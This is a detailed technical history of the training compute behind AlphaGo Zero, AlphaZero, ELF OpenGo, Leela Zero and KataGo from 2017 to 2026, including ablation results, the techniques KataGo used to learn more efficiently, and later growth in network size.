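At the published rate of 0.4 seconds a move, and assuming 150 to 200 moves a game, Zero's 4.9 million games contain between 9 and 12 years of thinking time. To fit that into three days, DeepMind must have run between 1,100 and 1,500 games at once. *AlphaZero Results* (McAllester, 2020) estimates about 8 years and a thousandfold parallelism. If each game had a machine with four TPUs, like the one Zero used in matches, the run occupied between 4,500 and 6,000 TPUs and took roughly 40 to 50 TPU-years. This total depends heavily on the assumption of one game per machine, and a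 more efficient arrangement would lower it.

By comparison, training AlphaGo Fan took about seven GPU-years in total, including the games for its value network. The ratio of those totals probably understates the increase in arithmetic, because DeepMind's *AlphaZero* equates a first-generation TPU running a trained network with a Titan V, a GPU from the end of 2017.

The 40-day run took about 12 times as much compute as the three-day run, assuming it kept to 1,600 playouts a move, because it played 5.9 times as many games with a network twice as deep. The pace of play supports this estimate. The three-day run produced 1.6 million games a day and the 40-day run about 725,000, which is roughly what the same machines would manage if each evaluation took twice as long. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?*, an outside estimate from 2018, puts the price of repeating the 40-day run at about $35 million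 in rented TPU time, but notes that Google's rental price probably included a healthy profit margin.

Zero reached AlphaGo Lee's strength halfway through its first run, after using perhaps 20 to 25 TPU-years, but no total has been published for AlphaGo Lee to compare with this. Even less has been published about Master's training. The second summit release describes Master as learning "much more quickly" than its predecessor but gives no figures for time, games or hardware.

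## AlphaZero and the public replications, 2017 to 2019

In December 2017, seven weeks after the AlphaGo Zero paper, DeepMind presented AlphaZero, a more general program that learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by one method. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported the first results. A year later, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues) gave the full account in *Science*. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, always from random weights, and Plaat notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

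### What AlphaZero changed

AlphaZero used almost the same network size, search and training method as AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. Most of the changes adapted the method to chess and shogi as well as Go, but several of them affected compute.

AlphaZero has no gating match, the test that a new AlphaGo Zero network had to pass before it could generate self-play games. Instead, it continually updates a single network and always uses the latest weights for self-play. The test games made up only about 6% of AlphaGo Zero's total, so dropping them saves little directly. The bigger saving can come from keeping the chips busy. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes how Facebook's researchers tried both arrangements for their own program and produced more than five times as many games on the same hardware without the match. In their gated version, every machine abandoned its unfinished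 games when a new network arrived, and a game took around an hour. DeepMind's games took little more than a minute, so DeepMind probably gained much less from removing the match.

AlphaZero also ran 800 playouts per move in self-play instead of 1,600. This halved the compute for each move, though a smaller search gives the policy a weaker training target.

DeepMind had tuned AlphaGo Zero's search with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next settings to try. For AlphaZero, it saved research compute by reusing the same settings for all three games, except for the amount of exploration noise and, in the *Science* version, the schedule for the learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment).

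Giving up the board's symmetries, by contrast, made training take more games. AlphaGo Zero rotated and mirrored the board to get eight training examples from each position. It also rotated or mirrored positions at random during the search to average out the network's errors. AlphaZero did neither, because it was also built for chess and shogi, which lack these symmetries since pawns move only forward. It therefore had to learn the same Go pattern separately in each orientation.

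### Two versions of the Go run

DeepMind generated AlphaZero's games on 5,000 first-generation TPUs and updated the weights on a small number of second-generation ones. The other details of the Go run changed between the preprint and the *Science* paper.

| | Preprint, 2017 | *Science*, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| TPUs for weight updates | 64 | 16 |
| Weight updates, 4,096 positions each | 700,000 | 700,000 |
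| Length of run | 34 hours | 13 days |
| Self-play games | 21 million | 140 million |
| Passed AlphaGo Lee | 8 hours, 165,000 updates | 30 hours, 74,000 updates |
| Score against three-day AlphaGo Zero | 60% | 61% |
| Self-play compute | 19 TPU-years | 178 TPU-years |

The last row multiplies the 5,000 self-play chips by the length of the run. Yamashita (2019) pointed out the new run length and number of games in *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, a post to a mailing list for Go programmers, and asked whether they were a typo. The figures for chess and shogi had stayed the same.

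A typo is unlikely because the figures within each version are consistent. In the preprint, 165,000 updates in 8 hours and 700,000 in 34 hours both work out to about 20,600 an hour. In the *Science* version, the rate is about 2,500 updates an hour up to AlphaGo Lee's level and 2,200 over the whole run. The game counts are also consistent with the training times. AlphaZero took 0.2 seconds a move in self-play. If 5,000 TPUs played one game each at a time, they would produce 21 million games in 34 hours at an average of 146 moves a game, and 140 million in 13 days at an average of 201. Both are plausible lengths for Go games.

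DeepMind therefore probably trained AlphaZero on Go a second time, with 200 games per weight update instead of 30. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) write in their announcement of the *Science* paper that the paper "confirms and updates" the preliminary results, but there is no known public explanation for the longer run. DeepMind may have wanted to prevent the network from memorising its games. Facebook's team found that training suffered with far fewer than 10 games per update, and AlphaZero could no longer use symmetries to vary its data.

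Wu's figure of 41 TPU-years for AlphaZero equals 5,000 TPUs running for three days. Comparisons that use it overstate the compute for the preprint's run by a factor of two and understate the compute for the *Science* run by a factor of four.

The published matches don't show that the extra compute made AlphaZero stronger. It scored almost the same against AlphaGo Zero in the preprint and in the *Science* paper, although chance can easily shift a 100-game result by ten games either way. The time limits also differed, with one minute a move in the preprint and three hours a game plus 15 seconds a move in *Science*.

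### AlphaZero and AlphaGo Zero at equal strength

In the preprint's run, AlphaZero passed AlphaGo Lee after 8 hours, compared with 36 hours for AlphaGo Zero. To get there, AlphaGo Zero played about 2.5 million games at 1,600 playouts a move, and AlphaZero played about 5 million at 800. At 150 moves a game, each used roughly 600 billion playouts, with networks of the same size. In the *Science* run, AlphaZero needed about 15 million games and 1.8 trillion playouts to pass AlphaGo Lee.

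AlphaZero was faster because DeepMind played about four times as many games at once. The method doesn't seem to have needed less arithmetic to reach this level. Its smaller searches apparently saved about as much arithmetic as the loss of symmetries added. This comparison is rough, since it assumes a steady pace of play and DeepMind measured AlphaGo Zero's strength at 0.4 seconds a move and AlphaZero's at one second. Tian and colleagues say AlphaZero matched the fully trained three-day AlphaGo Zero in eight hours, but Silver and colleagues say it took eight hours to pass AlphaGo Lee, a much weaker program.

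Measured over complete training runs, the preprint's AlphaZero used about a fifth of the compute of the 40-day AlphaGo Zero run, while the *Science* version used slightly more than that run. OpenAI's later estimate that AlphaZero needed 8 times less compute than AlphaGo Zero therefore depends on which runs are compared.

AlphaZero's figures also suggest a lower total for AlphaGo Zero. The earlier estimate of 40 to 50 TPU-years for the three-day run assumed that every self-play game had a machine with four TPUs. AlphaZero's figures are consistent with one TPU per game in Go, and also in chess and shogi, where the same calculation gives ordinary average game lengths of 92 and 112 moves, counting both players' moves. AlphaZero and AlphaGo Zero both made 4,000 playouts a second in self-play, so AlphaGo Zero probably needed only one TPU per game too. In that case, its three-day run took 9 to 12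 TPU-years and its 40-day run took roughly 110 to 140.

In a footnote to the eight-hour figure, Silver and colleagues add that AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero ultimately trained for 100 times as long. A hundred times eight hours is about 33 days, which is close to Zero's 40 days and suggests that Master also trained for a month or more.

### ELF OpenGo

DeepMind released neither its code nor its trained networks, so other researchers had to rebuild the method to check it. Facebook's ELF OpenGo used 2,000 Nvidia V100 data-centre GPUs for self-play and eight more for the weight updates. Like AlphaZero, it updated its network continuously, but it kept AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 playouts a move.

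The main run lasted about 16 days and produced 20 million games. Tian and colleagues took their final network 13 to 14 days in, which gives the total of 74 GPU-years. They report superhuman play after nine days, or about 49 GPU-years.

GPUs are most efficient when they evaluate many positions together, so the team ran 32 self-play workers on each GPU and combined their requests into batches of up to 128 positions. Each GPU made about one move a second, which the team estimates was roughly half the speed of a TPU in AlphaGo Zero's self-play. At that speed, 74 GPU-years are equivalent to roughly 30 to 37 TPU-years, which is more than AlphaZero's preprint run used and far less than its *Science* run.

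ELF OpenGo's well-known 20–0 record against professionals comes from an earlier prototype. The team had trained it by April 2018 with a mixture of the AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero procedures, and changed the code along the way, so nobody can reproduce it exactly. It played five games against each of four professionals from the world's top 30, including Kim Ji-seok, then ranked third, and Shin Jin-seo, ranked fifth. The professionals had no time limit. The prototype ran on one GPU and took 50 seconds a move, enough for about 80,000 playouts.

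The final network is about 150 Elo points stronger than the prototype, so it is almost certainly superhuman with the same amount of search. The matches don't establish that either network is superhuman at 1,600 playouts, a fiftieth of the number the prototype used against the professionals.

The strength of ELF's network swung up and down throughout training, even against weaker opponents, and lowering the learning rate didn't reduce the swings. Ratings based only on games between successive networks hid much of this, because they rise whenever a network beats the one just before it. When the team played a tournament among networks from the whole run, it found a drop in strength between updates 300,000 and 400,000. In the *Science* paper, by contrast, Silver and colleagues report that all their independent training runs of AlphaZero performed similarly. AlphaZero had more games per update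 than ELF's 13, which may have helped.

Near the start of the run, the network also overrated White's chances, so Black resigned too early and the games became too similar to learn much from. Sampling equal numbers of Black wins and White wins for training fixed this.

ELF never fully mastered ladders, the long forced sequences of threatened captures. Tian and colleagues tested it on 100 ladder positions during training. Its play improved while the learning rate stayed constant, got worse each time they lowered the rate, and then recovered. Increasing the search from 1,600 to 6,400 playouts helped, but ELF still made mistakes. A ladder can cross the whole board, and whether it works often depends on a single distant stone. The team suspects that convolutional networks are poorly suited to such patterns and memorise particular cases instead of learning the general rule.

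### Leela Zero

Leela Zero divided the work of training among volunteers. The Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto released it on 25 October 2017, a week after the AlphaGo Zero paper. According to its project page, the program is a fairly faithful copy of AlphaGo Zero that lacks only the trained weights, and recomputing them would take about 1,700 years on commodity hardware. A thousand such computers running continuously would need about 20 months. In practice, Leela Zero took more than a year to reach the top level, according to Wu.

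The volunteers started with a small network and moved to larger ones as the program improved. Early self-play games are poor whatever the size of the network, so a small one can produce them with a fraction of the compute. By late April 2018 Leela Zero's network had 15 blocks and 192 channels, and its last networks had 40 blocks.

Wu had to estimate part of its total training compute because some of the training data is no longer online. He also notes that bugs slowed learning during the first 10 to 15% of the run, so a run without them would probably have needed less compute.

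Leela Zero also learned from games generated with ELF's prototype networks, which were much stronger at the time. With 50 seconds a move on each side, the prototype had beaten the April 2018 version of Leela Zero by 980 games to 18, a lead of about 700 Elo points. Wu's total for Leela Zero leaves out the compute used to generate the ELF training games. Facebook had also trained the ELF networks on its own GPUs, so Leela Zero's final strength doesn't show how far the method could go on volunteers' computers alone.

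### What it took to repeat DeepMind's result

Tian and colleagues list other open-source versions, including AQ, MiniGo and Tencent's PhoenixGo, and judge them about as strong as Leela Zero. Together with ELF, these programs show that the published method worked without DeepMind's code or its TPUs.

But DeepMind's papers left out several settings that affect playing strength. Facebook's team had to find its own value for k, the constant that controls exploration in the search. It also had to choose the virtual loss, a temporary penalty that stops parallel playouts from all following the same path. With a virtual loss of 0.1 instead of 1, the prototype won only 22% of its games against the standard version. More seriously, the team once accidentally gave the policy term in the training loss 1/362 of its intended weight, and the program reached about amateur dan level and then barely improved.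 The 74 GPU-years exclude such trials and the prototype's training.

Few groups could pay even for the main run. Tian and colleagues say that most researchers could not get the thousands of TPUs DeepMind used, and their replication took 2,000 data-centre GPUs for two weeks. The alternative was to recruit volunteers and wait more than a year.

ELF probably used more compute than its method needed. The team made 500,000 weight updates at each of three learning rates. It concluded from the win rates during training that 250,000 at each could have produced a similarly strong program, which would have halved the run.

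## KataGo's changes to self-play learning, 2019

Repeating DeepMind's result had taken Facebook 2,000 GPUs and Leela Zero more than a year of volunteers' computer time. David Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, tried to repeat it with much less self-play. In an early 2019 post on Jane Street's blog, he describes KataGo as a research project he had started outside work about a year before. He began by training networks on human games, but testing many of his ideas required at least part of a self-play run, and Jane Street provided compute for those runs.

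KataGo has the same learning loop as AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. It starts from random weights and uses no human games. Wu changed how the program divides its playouts among moves, what the network predicts, and what information it receives about the board.

### The two runs of 2019

The first run lasted seven days in February 2019. It used V100 GPUs, as ELF OpenGo had, starting with 16 for self-play, two for testing new networks and one or two for training. Wu increased the self-play GPUs to 24 and then 32 as the searches grew. The program played 2.5 million games, and its network ended at 15 blocks and 192 channels. By then it was almost as strong as LZ130, a Leela Zero network that Wu rates as a strong professional or slightly better. At 6,400 visits a move, KataGo won 226 of 500 games against LZ130.

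Wu compares self-play compute across networks of different sizes by counting *equivalent queries*. One equivalent query is one evaluation of a network with 20 blocks and 256 channels, and an evaluation of a smaller network counts as a fraction of an equivalent query.

| Level on good hardware | KataGo, first run | Leela Zero | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong club player | 0.56 billion queries | 46 billion | 82 |
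| Top amateur | 2.5 billion | 85 billion | 34 |
| Strong professional or better | 30 billion | 157 billion | 5 |

KataGo's compute advantage over Leela Zero shrank from about 80-fold to fivefold as the programs got stronger. The early ratios are high partly because bugs slowed the first part of Leela Zero's run. In a later post on Jane Street's blog, Wu says his comparison is a little unfair to Leela Zero at the very beginning and probably much too generous to it after that.

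The second run took 19 days in May and June 2019 and used 26 to 27 V100s on average, never more than 28. It surpassed the first run after three and a half days, or at most 98 GPU-days. The first run had used between 130 and 245 GPU-days to reach the same strength. Wu attributes the improvement to major bug fixes, minor optimisations and better settings. By these figures, those changes cut the GPU time by between 25% and 60%.

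The run produced 4.2 million games and 241 million training positions, using a network that grew in four steps. The run history on KataGo's project page lists the day each network size played its last self-play games and its rating at that point.

| Network | Last day of self-play | Elo | Compute per evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 blocks, 96 channels | 0.75 | −1,146 | 0.04 |
| 10 blocks, 128 channels | 1.75 | −476 | 0.13 |
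| 15 blocks, 192 channels | 7.5 | 327 | 0.42 |
| 20 blocks, 256 channels | 19 | 908 | 1 |

These ratings come from a pool of mostly KataGo networks, so they can't be compared with the ratings DeepMind published for AlphaGo. Within the pool, the network gained 670 points in one day going from its first size to its second, and 581 points in the last eleven and a half days.

### The matches with ELF OpenGo

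KataGo's final network played three 400-game matches against ELF on one V100, under different settings. It won 239, 246 and 254 games, leads of 69, 81 and 96 Elo points. An equally strong program would win 239 or more games out of 400 less than once in ten thousand matches, so chance is not a plausible explanation for these wins. Network size doesn't explain them either, because both networks had 20 blocks and 256 channels.

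Wu puts KataGo's self-play compute at about a fiftieth of ELF's. This ratio compares two complete runs, not the least compute each method needed. He also estimates that KataGo used about a tenth as much compute as Leela Zero. That comparison holds around KataGo's level, because Leela Zero later trained stronger networks. KataGo's project page places the June network near LZ200, a Leela Zero network with twice as many blocks, at equal visits. The page gives a rough guess of 1,250 to 1,450 for the later LZ272's rating, on the scale where the June network has 908.

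The evidence that KataGo was superhuman is indirect. KataGo beat ELF's final network, which was stronger than the ELF prototype that had won all 20 of its games against top professionals. Like ELF, a program at this level could still badly misjudge some kinds of position. Wu later described two weaknesses of the self-taught programs of the time in a post on Jane Street's blog: fights that spread across much of the board and certain unusual shapes.

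Problem 120 of *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713, combines both, and the June network could not handle it. Wu trained that network for another week on the same 28 GPUs, starting about 70% of the self-play games from positions in the problem. Afterwards KataGo found most of the surprising tactics that human analysts had discovered and suggested three departures from their best line. The extra week to address this one weakness used more than a third as much GPU time as the whole main run.

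### How Wu tested each technique

The second run combined many changes, so Wu used his two-day ablation runs to work out which of them mattered. He took networks from these runs and the main run, had them play 147,000 rating games against each other, and compared the runs' strength after 2.5 billion equivalent queries of self-play. He used the difference in strength to estimate how much more compute a run would need to reach the same level without a given technique.

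| Technique removed | Compute for the same strength | Specific to Go? |
|---|---|---|
| Playout cap randomisation | 1.37 times | No |
| Forced playouts and policy target pruning | 1.25 times | No |
| Global pooling | 1.60 times | No |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 times | No |
| Predicting ownership and score | 1.65 times | Yes |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1.55 times | Yes |

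No single technique accounts for more than a small part of the 50-fold saving.

### Playout cap randomisation: more games from the same compute

The value output has far less data to learn from than the policy output because it gets only one result per game, and a late blunder may decide that result. To train the value output, a program should play as many games as possible, with small searches. The first AlphaGo's value network had even learned well from games played without any search.

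But small searches are bad for training the policy output. With few playouts, a search mostly follows the policy's existing move probabilities and corrects only the worst blunders. Wu cites earlier Leela Zero experiments suggesting that the policy learns most per unit of compute with several hundred to a few thousand playouts a move.

KataGo mixes full and fast searches. It runs a full search of 600 visits on a random quarter of the moves and stores those positions for training. It runs a fast search of 100 visits on the rest and stores nothing. Later in the run, the limits rise to 1,000 and 200 visits. The fast searches leave out the exploration noise because they are used only to continue the game with good moves.

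At the first setting, a search averages 0.25 × 600 + 0.75 × 100 = 225 visits. Suppose a program has a budget of 360,000 visits and its games last 200 moves.

| | Visits per game | Games | Full searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 visits on every move | 120,000 | 3 | 600 |
| 600 on a quarter of moves, 100 on the rest | 45,000 | 8 | 400 |

With the same compute, the mixed scheme produces eight game results instead of three, but a third fewer training positions for the policy. At the later setting, it averages 400 visits per move, which allows two and a half times as many games as a fixed 1,000 visits would.

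For the first run, Wu compared the mixed scheme with using one medium-sized search for every move, of either 200 or 600 visits. The programs with fixed searches both learned more slowly. He warns that this test somewhat exaggerates the benefit, because he had chosen KataGo's other settings to suit the amount of data the mixed scheme produces. The 600-visit program made up part of the difference when he doubled the number of recent positions it learned from. In the ablations for the second run, training without the mixed scheme needed 1.37 times as much compute.

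KataGo's whole run also took much less compute than ELF's partly because its searches were smaller on average. Tian and colleagues trained ELF on 20 million games with 1,600 playouts per move. KataGo played about a fifth as many games, with a quarter to a seventh as many visits per move. Together these differences reduced compute by a factor of roughly 20 to 35, before counting the smaller networks KataGo used in its first week. KataGo could play fewer games only because it learned more from each one.

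### Forced playouts and policy target pruning

Like AlphaGo Zero, KataGo adds random noise at the root of the search, but Wu noticed in informal tests that the noise alone often fails to reveal a good move. The network may undervalue the position right after the move, and the move's value may become clear only several moves later. The search drops the move after one or two bad evaluations, before it reaches those later positions.

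KataGo therefore guarantees a minimum number of playouts to every move at the root that has received at least one. For a move c, the minimum is

n(c) = √(2 · P(c) · total playouts)

where P(c) is the policy's probability for c after the noise. If P(c) is 0.02 and the search has made 600 playouts so far, the minimum is √24, or about five. Until c has that many, the search treats it as the most urgent move. On average this adds no more than a few percent to the playouts.

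Most of these moves are bad, and the policy output learns to imitate the search's playout counts, so the forced playouts would teach it to play bad moves more often. KataGo therefore removes forced playouts from the counts before it stores the position. It finds the move with the most playouts and calculates that move's score under the usual selection rule. It then subtracts up to n(c) playouts from every other move, stopping before the move's score would reach the leading move's score. If a move has only one playout left, KataGo removes that too.

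For example, suppose the leading move has a probability of 0.5, an average value of 0.2 and 500 of 600 playouts, which gives it a score of 0.23. A noise move has a probability of 0.02, an average value of −0.3 and five playouts. Its score is −0.21 with five playouts and −0.03 with one, still below the leader's, so KataGo can subtract four. Subtracting the fifth would raise the score to 0.24, above the leader's, but the rule for single playouts removes it, so the policy output isn't trained on any of the move's playouts.

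If the move had turned out to be good, the search would have given it more playouts anyway because of its high value. Its score would also have stayed close to the leading move's, so KataGo could have subtracted very few of its playouts. This lets KataGo explore more widely without training the policy output to favor moves that turned out badly. The subtraction can also remove playouts that the search chose freely, if it spent them on a move early on and later found a much better one.

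Without forced playouts and pruning, training needed 1.25 times as much compute, the smallest factor of the six.

### Global pooling: information from the whole board

Each convolution passes information only between neighbouring points, so information needs many layers to cross the board. In KataGo's smallest network it can travel only 14 points, but opposite edges of the board are 18 points apart. Larger networks have enough layers to connect the whole board.

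This matters in ko fights, for example, where a player who may not recapture at once makes a threat elsewhere and recaptures after the opponent answers it. Whether a ko is worth fighting therefore depends on how many threats each side has across the whole board.

Wu added layers that summarise the whole board. A global pooling layer takes a set of channels and calculates three numbers for each: the average over all points, the same average scaled by the size of the board, and the maximum. The network multiplies these numbers by a matrix of learned weights and adds each result to every point in one of its other channels. If one channel has learned to mark ko threats, for instance, its maximum shows whether there are any and its average shows how many. The next layer can use that information at every point on the board.

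KataGo has such layers in a few of its residual blocks and in both outputs. In the two smallest networks, 32 channels supply the summary in these blocks and the rest receive it. Before he started with self-play, Wu tested the idea in networks trained on human games. Those networks learned to handle ko even when their convolutions could not reach far enough across the board. He notes that a similar method from image recognition, Squeeze-and-Excitation, might work better still.

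In the ablations for the first run, the program without global pooling learned faster at the very start and then fell behind. Wu suspects that beginner-level play doesn't need information about the whole board. He also suggests that the pooling layers may let the network tell board sizes apart, so that what it learns on small boards carries over less well to large ones. By the comparison point in the second set of runs, the program without pooling was clearly behind.

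### Predicting the opponent's reply

KataGo's network has a second policy output, which predicts how the search will weight the possible moves on the opponent's next turn. KataGo uses this output only for training, never to choose moves. To predict the reply, the network has to learn features that capture what a move threatens and which answers it leaves open, and the main policy output can use the same features.

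Wu took the idea from Darkforest, an earlier Facebook program that learned from human games. In *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, Tian and Zhu (2015) trained versions of Darkforest's network to predict the next one, two or three moves. Against the program Pachi, the networks that predicted two or three moves had win rates 10 to 15 percentage points higher than the network that predicted one. Predicting further ahead brought diminishing returns.

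The Darkforest networks predicted the next human move only about two percentage points more accurately than earlier work, but their results against other programs improved far more. Tian and Zhu had the network predict three moves to push it towards a plan instead of a single move. They found that this more than doubled the size of the corrections that training made near the output, but hardly increased those in the lowest layers. They suggest that the corrections for the three predictions partly cancel out in the lower layers, leaving the features that all three need.

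KataGo predicts only one extra move and gives it 0.15 times the weight of the main policy term. In informal early tests, Wu found the benefit very small. His ablation runs suggest a larger benefit, since training without this prediction needed 1.30 times as much compute. The method relies on no feature of Go except that players take turns, so he expects it could help wherever producing training data uses most of the resources.

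### Predicting ownership and score

Two further predictions account for the largest factor in the table. KataGo's network predicts who will own each point at the end of the game and gives a probability for every possible final score. Earlier programs had tried both kinds of target when training on human games. The network in *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* had one output for ownership and another that estimated the chance of winning under a range of komi values. According to Wu, the extra targets made that network's predictions of game results more accurate and the program using it mildly stronger. Tian and Zhu also tried predicting final territory and found that their network learned faster.

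In self-play, the targets address *credit assignment*, which means working out which part of a position caused the result. Suppose the network predicts that a group of 20 black stones will survive, but White captures it and Black loses the game. If the network is trained only on the result, nothing indicates which of the board's 361 points mattered, and it may need many similar games to connect the defeat with that group. The ownership target marks the 20 points where the prediction was wrong.

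The training loss for one point is

−[(1 + o)/2 · ln((1 + q)/2) + (1 − o)/2 · ln((1 − q)/2)]

where o is 1 if the current player ends up owning the point and −1 if the opponent does, and q is the network's prediction on the same scale. A prediction of 0.8 means 90% confidence that the point belongs to the current player. If that is right, the loss is 0.11. If the opponent captures the stone there, it is 2.30. Training therefore changes the network most where it was confidently wrong. Wu averages this loss over the board and gives it the same weight as the game's result.

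In Wu's tests, the benefit continued at strong amateur level, even though the network learns at beginner level that owning more of the board wins the game. He thinks this is because games between strong players still depend on whether particular groups live or die, though he says he has no formal evidence for this.

The score target has two parts. One rewards the network for giving a high probability to the exact final score. The other compares cumulative probabilities, so it penalizes a thirty-point miss more than a two-point miss. Neither the score target nor the ownership target adds more games. All 361 ownership labels come from the same game and are largely affected by the same luck, so KataGo still benefits from playing more games with smaller searches.

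These targets are also why KataGo, unlike AlphaGo Zero, always plays its games to the end. A resigned game has no final score and leaves the ownership of many points undecided. If both sides have estimated for five turns that one of them has less than a 5% chance of winning, KataGo uses smaller searches and gives the positions less weight in training.

The search itself also aims for points as well as wins. To the value of winning or losing, KataGo adds

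0.5 · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀)/B)

where x is the final score difference, x₀ the score that the network expects before the search begins, and B the width of the board. (In the first run, Wu lowered the factor of 0.5 to 0.3 as training went on.) On the full board, finishing ten points better than expected adds 0.15. Since a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, that is worth as much as an extra 8 percentage points in the chance of winning. The curve flattens for large differences, so the program gains little from gambling on a huge victory.

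When a game is already decided, almost every move has the same chance of winning. A program trained only to win then has no basis for choosing between them, so its policy output learns from nearly arbitrary choices. Including the score keeps good moves distinguishable from bad ones. Wu's ablations for the first run show that removing the score alone slowed learning. Including the score also made KataGo popular for handicap games. Wu explains in a later post on Jane Street's blog that programs trained like AlphaZero play extremely badly when they are far behind and every move looks lost.

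Without the ownership and score targets, KataGo needed 1.65 times as much compute.

### Go-specific inputs

KataGo brought back some of the hand-made inputs that AlphaGo Zero had dropped. Besides the stones and the latest moves, its network receives layers that mark

- stones in groups with one, two or three adjacent empty points
- stones that the opponent can capture in a ladder, and moves that would start such a capture
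- areas that a player can't lose even if the opponent makes any number of moves in a row

Ordinary code computes these features for every position. The ladder layers matter most for a comparison with ELF, which never fully learned ladders from 20 million games, because KataGo's network receives the results of ladders as input.

Another input concerns komi. Nearly every point on the board has an owner at the end of the game, so the difference in score usually changes in steps of two. Whether one more point of komi can change the winner therefore depends on whether the board has an odd or even number of points. Wu says this is extremely hard for a network to learn by itself. This parity effect matters because KataGo trains with various rules and komi values, on boards from 9 by 9 to 19 by 19.

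KataGo also uses the analysis of safe areas to save time. Once every part of the board safely belongs to one player or the other, it ends the game and skips the moves that would only capture dead stones.

Training needed 1.55 times as much compute when Wu removed these inputs and shortcuts. He concedes that they are arguably a departure from learning the game from its rules alone. Still, they contain facts about captures and safety rather than advice about good play, and they explain only a small part of KataGo's efficiency.

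### Growing networks and other savings

Some of KataGo's compute savings don't appear in the ablation table. The most important of these is probably the growing network. KataGo started with a small network and moved to larger ones, as Leela Zero had done, while ELF used 20 blocks throughout. Wu trained each larger network from scratch on the games that the smaller one was producing, and switched to it once its predictions were better. This extra training took little compute compared with the self-play.

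By a rough estimate from the dates of the switches, the games KataGo played in its first seven and a half days would have taken about 39 days with the final network on the same GPUs. The whole run would then have lasted 51 days instead of 19, or 2.7 times as long. The true saving is probably smaller, because a large network might have needed fewer early games and small networks don't use a GPU as fully.

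KataGo also changed how much of its past self-play data it trained on as a run progressed. Games from the first hours soon become useless because the program improves quickly, while later games stay useful for longer. Under the formula for the first run, the network trained on about the latest half of all positions when there were a million, and on about the latest tenth, or 17 million, by the end.

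Wu kept the test match for new networks but made it much smaller. In the first run, a candidate had to win 100 of 200 games at 300 visits a move. Each test took about a tenth as many playouts as AlphaGo Zero's, which used 400 games at 1,600 playouts a move. Because half the games was enough to pass, the match only kept out networks that had become worse.

Some other changes used extra compute to train the program on a wider range of positions. In 5% of the first run's games, KataGo started from an unusual opening and adjusted komi to make the game fair again. In 2.5% of positions, it briefly tried an alternative move and searched for the best answer, so the network would learn to punish odd moves.

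A version of KataGo trained only on the full board learned slightly more slowly at first than the version trained on several board sizes, but later became slightly stronger on the full board. KataGo could therefore have reached its full-board strength with somewhat less compute if it had been trained on that size alone.

### Combining the six factors

The six factors multiply to 9.1. The four general techniques account for a factor of 3.6, and the two that depend on Go account for a factor of 2.6. This suggests that more than half of the measured improvement could carry over to other games, although Wu tested the techniques only in Go.

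The product assumes that each technique would help as much without the others as it does alongside them, which is unlikely. For example, playout cap randomisation and the ownership target both make up for the shortage of game results. If Wu removes one, the other partly compensates, so removing both could slow learning by more than the product of their two factors. The product may also be too high, because Wu chose the program's settings with all the techniques in place and did not adjust them for each ablation run.

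All six factors were measured early in training. In the first run, 2.5 billion queries produced a program at about top amateur level. The second run learned faster but still took three and a half days to reach the level of LZ130, and the ablation runs stopped after about two days. How much each technique contributed between professional strength and ELF's level is unknown. Those contributions could differ from the early ones, since removing global pooling helped at first and hurt later.

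Longer ablation runs would have taken a lot of compute. Ten runs of 2.5 billion queries each already total 25 billion, nearly as many as the entire first run.

Wu expected some techniques might become harmful late in a long training run. Fast searches lower the quality of play, which could matter more when the remaining improvements are small. The extra predictions take up part of the network's capacity, which a program near its peak might better use for choosing moves. In the paper's first version, he suggested weakening or removing such techniques near the end, but he had not tested this.

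He also warns that he did not carefully tune the weights of the terms in the training loss. According to KataGo's project page, his next run learned between 1.5 and 2 times as efficiently, so the 2019 settings left room for improvement.

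## Cheaper rebuilds and a costlier KataGo, 2020 to 2026

After 2019, people applied KataGo's efficiency gains in two ways. Wu and a group of volunteers used far more compute than before to make KataGo stronger, while other programmers tried to build strong programs with a few GPUs.

### KataGo's training grew about thirtyfold

| KataGo training | V100 GPU-days | Compared with 2019 |
|---|---|---|
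| Main run, 2019 | 513 | 1 |
| Third major run, 2020 | 6,730 | 13 times |
| Strongest network in a 2023 study | Over 15,000 | About 30 times |

Because the third run also learned more efficiently, Wu would have needed roughly 20 to 26 times the 2019 compute to get the same result with the 2019 method.

Volunteers then took over the self-play, sending in games from their own computers. Their GPUs differ in speed, so any total has to be expressed in terms of one type of GPU. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the strongest KataGo network of the time took over 15,000 V100-equivalent GPU-days to train. The paper also reports training a program to attack KataGo in 20.4 V100 GPU-days, or 0.13% of the network's training compute. Allowing for rounding, that percentage implies a total between about 15,100 and 16,300 GPU-days, or 29 to 32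 times the 2019 run.

None of this raised the compute needed for superhuman play, because the 2019 network had already reached that level. The extra compute did not remove every weakness, since Wang and colleagues' attacking programs could still beat the newer network.

### Larger networks and different training weights

Part of the extra compute went into larger networks. The network Wang and colleagues studied had 40 blocks and 256 channels, so by Wu's formula each evaluation took twice as much compute as in the final 2019 network. The stable release of spring 2026 had 40 blocks and 768 channels, so by the same formula each evaluation took 18 times as much compute as in the 2019 network.

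That overstates the increase, because KataGo had switched to a kind of block that needs less compute, the *nested bottleneck*. An ordinary residual block runs two 3 by 3 convolutions on all C channels, which takes about 2 × 9 × C² = 18C² multiplications per point. A nested bottleneck block first combines the C channels into half as many, runs four 3 by 3 convolutions on those, and expands the result back to C. The four convolutions take 4 × 9 × (C/2)² = 9C² multiplications, and the two conversions add C². The new block has twice as many 3 by 3 convolutions but uses only a little over half as many multiplications. An evaluation by the 2026 network takes roughly ten times as much compute as one by the 2019 network.

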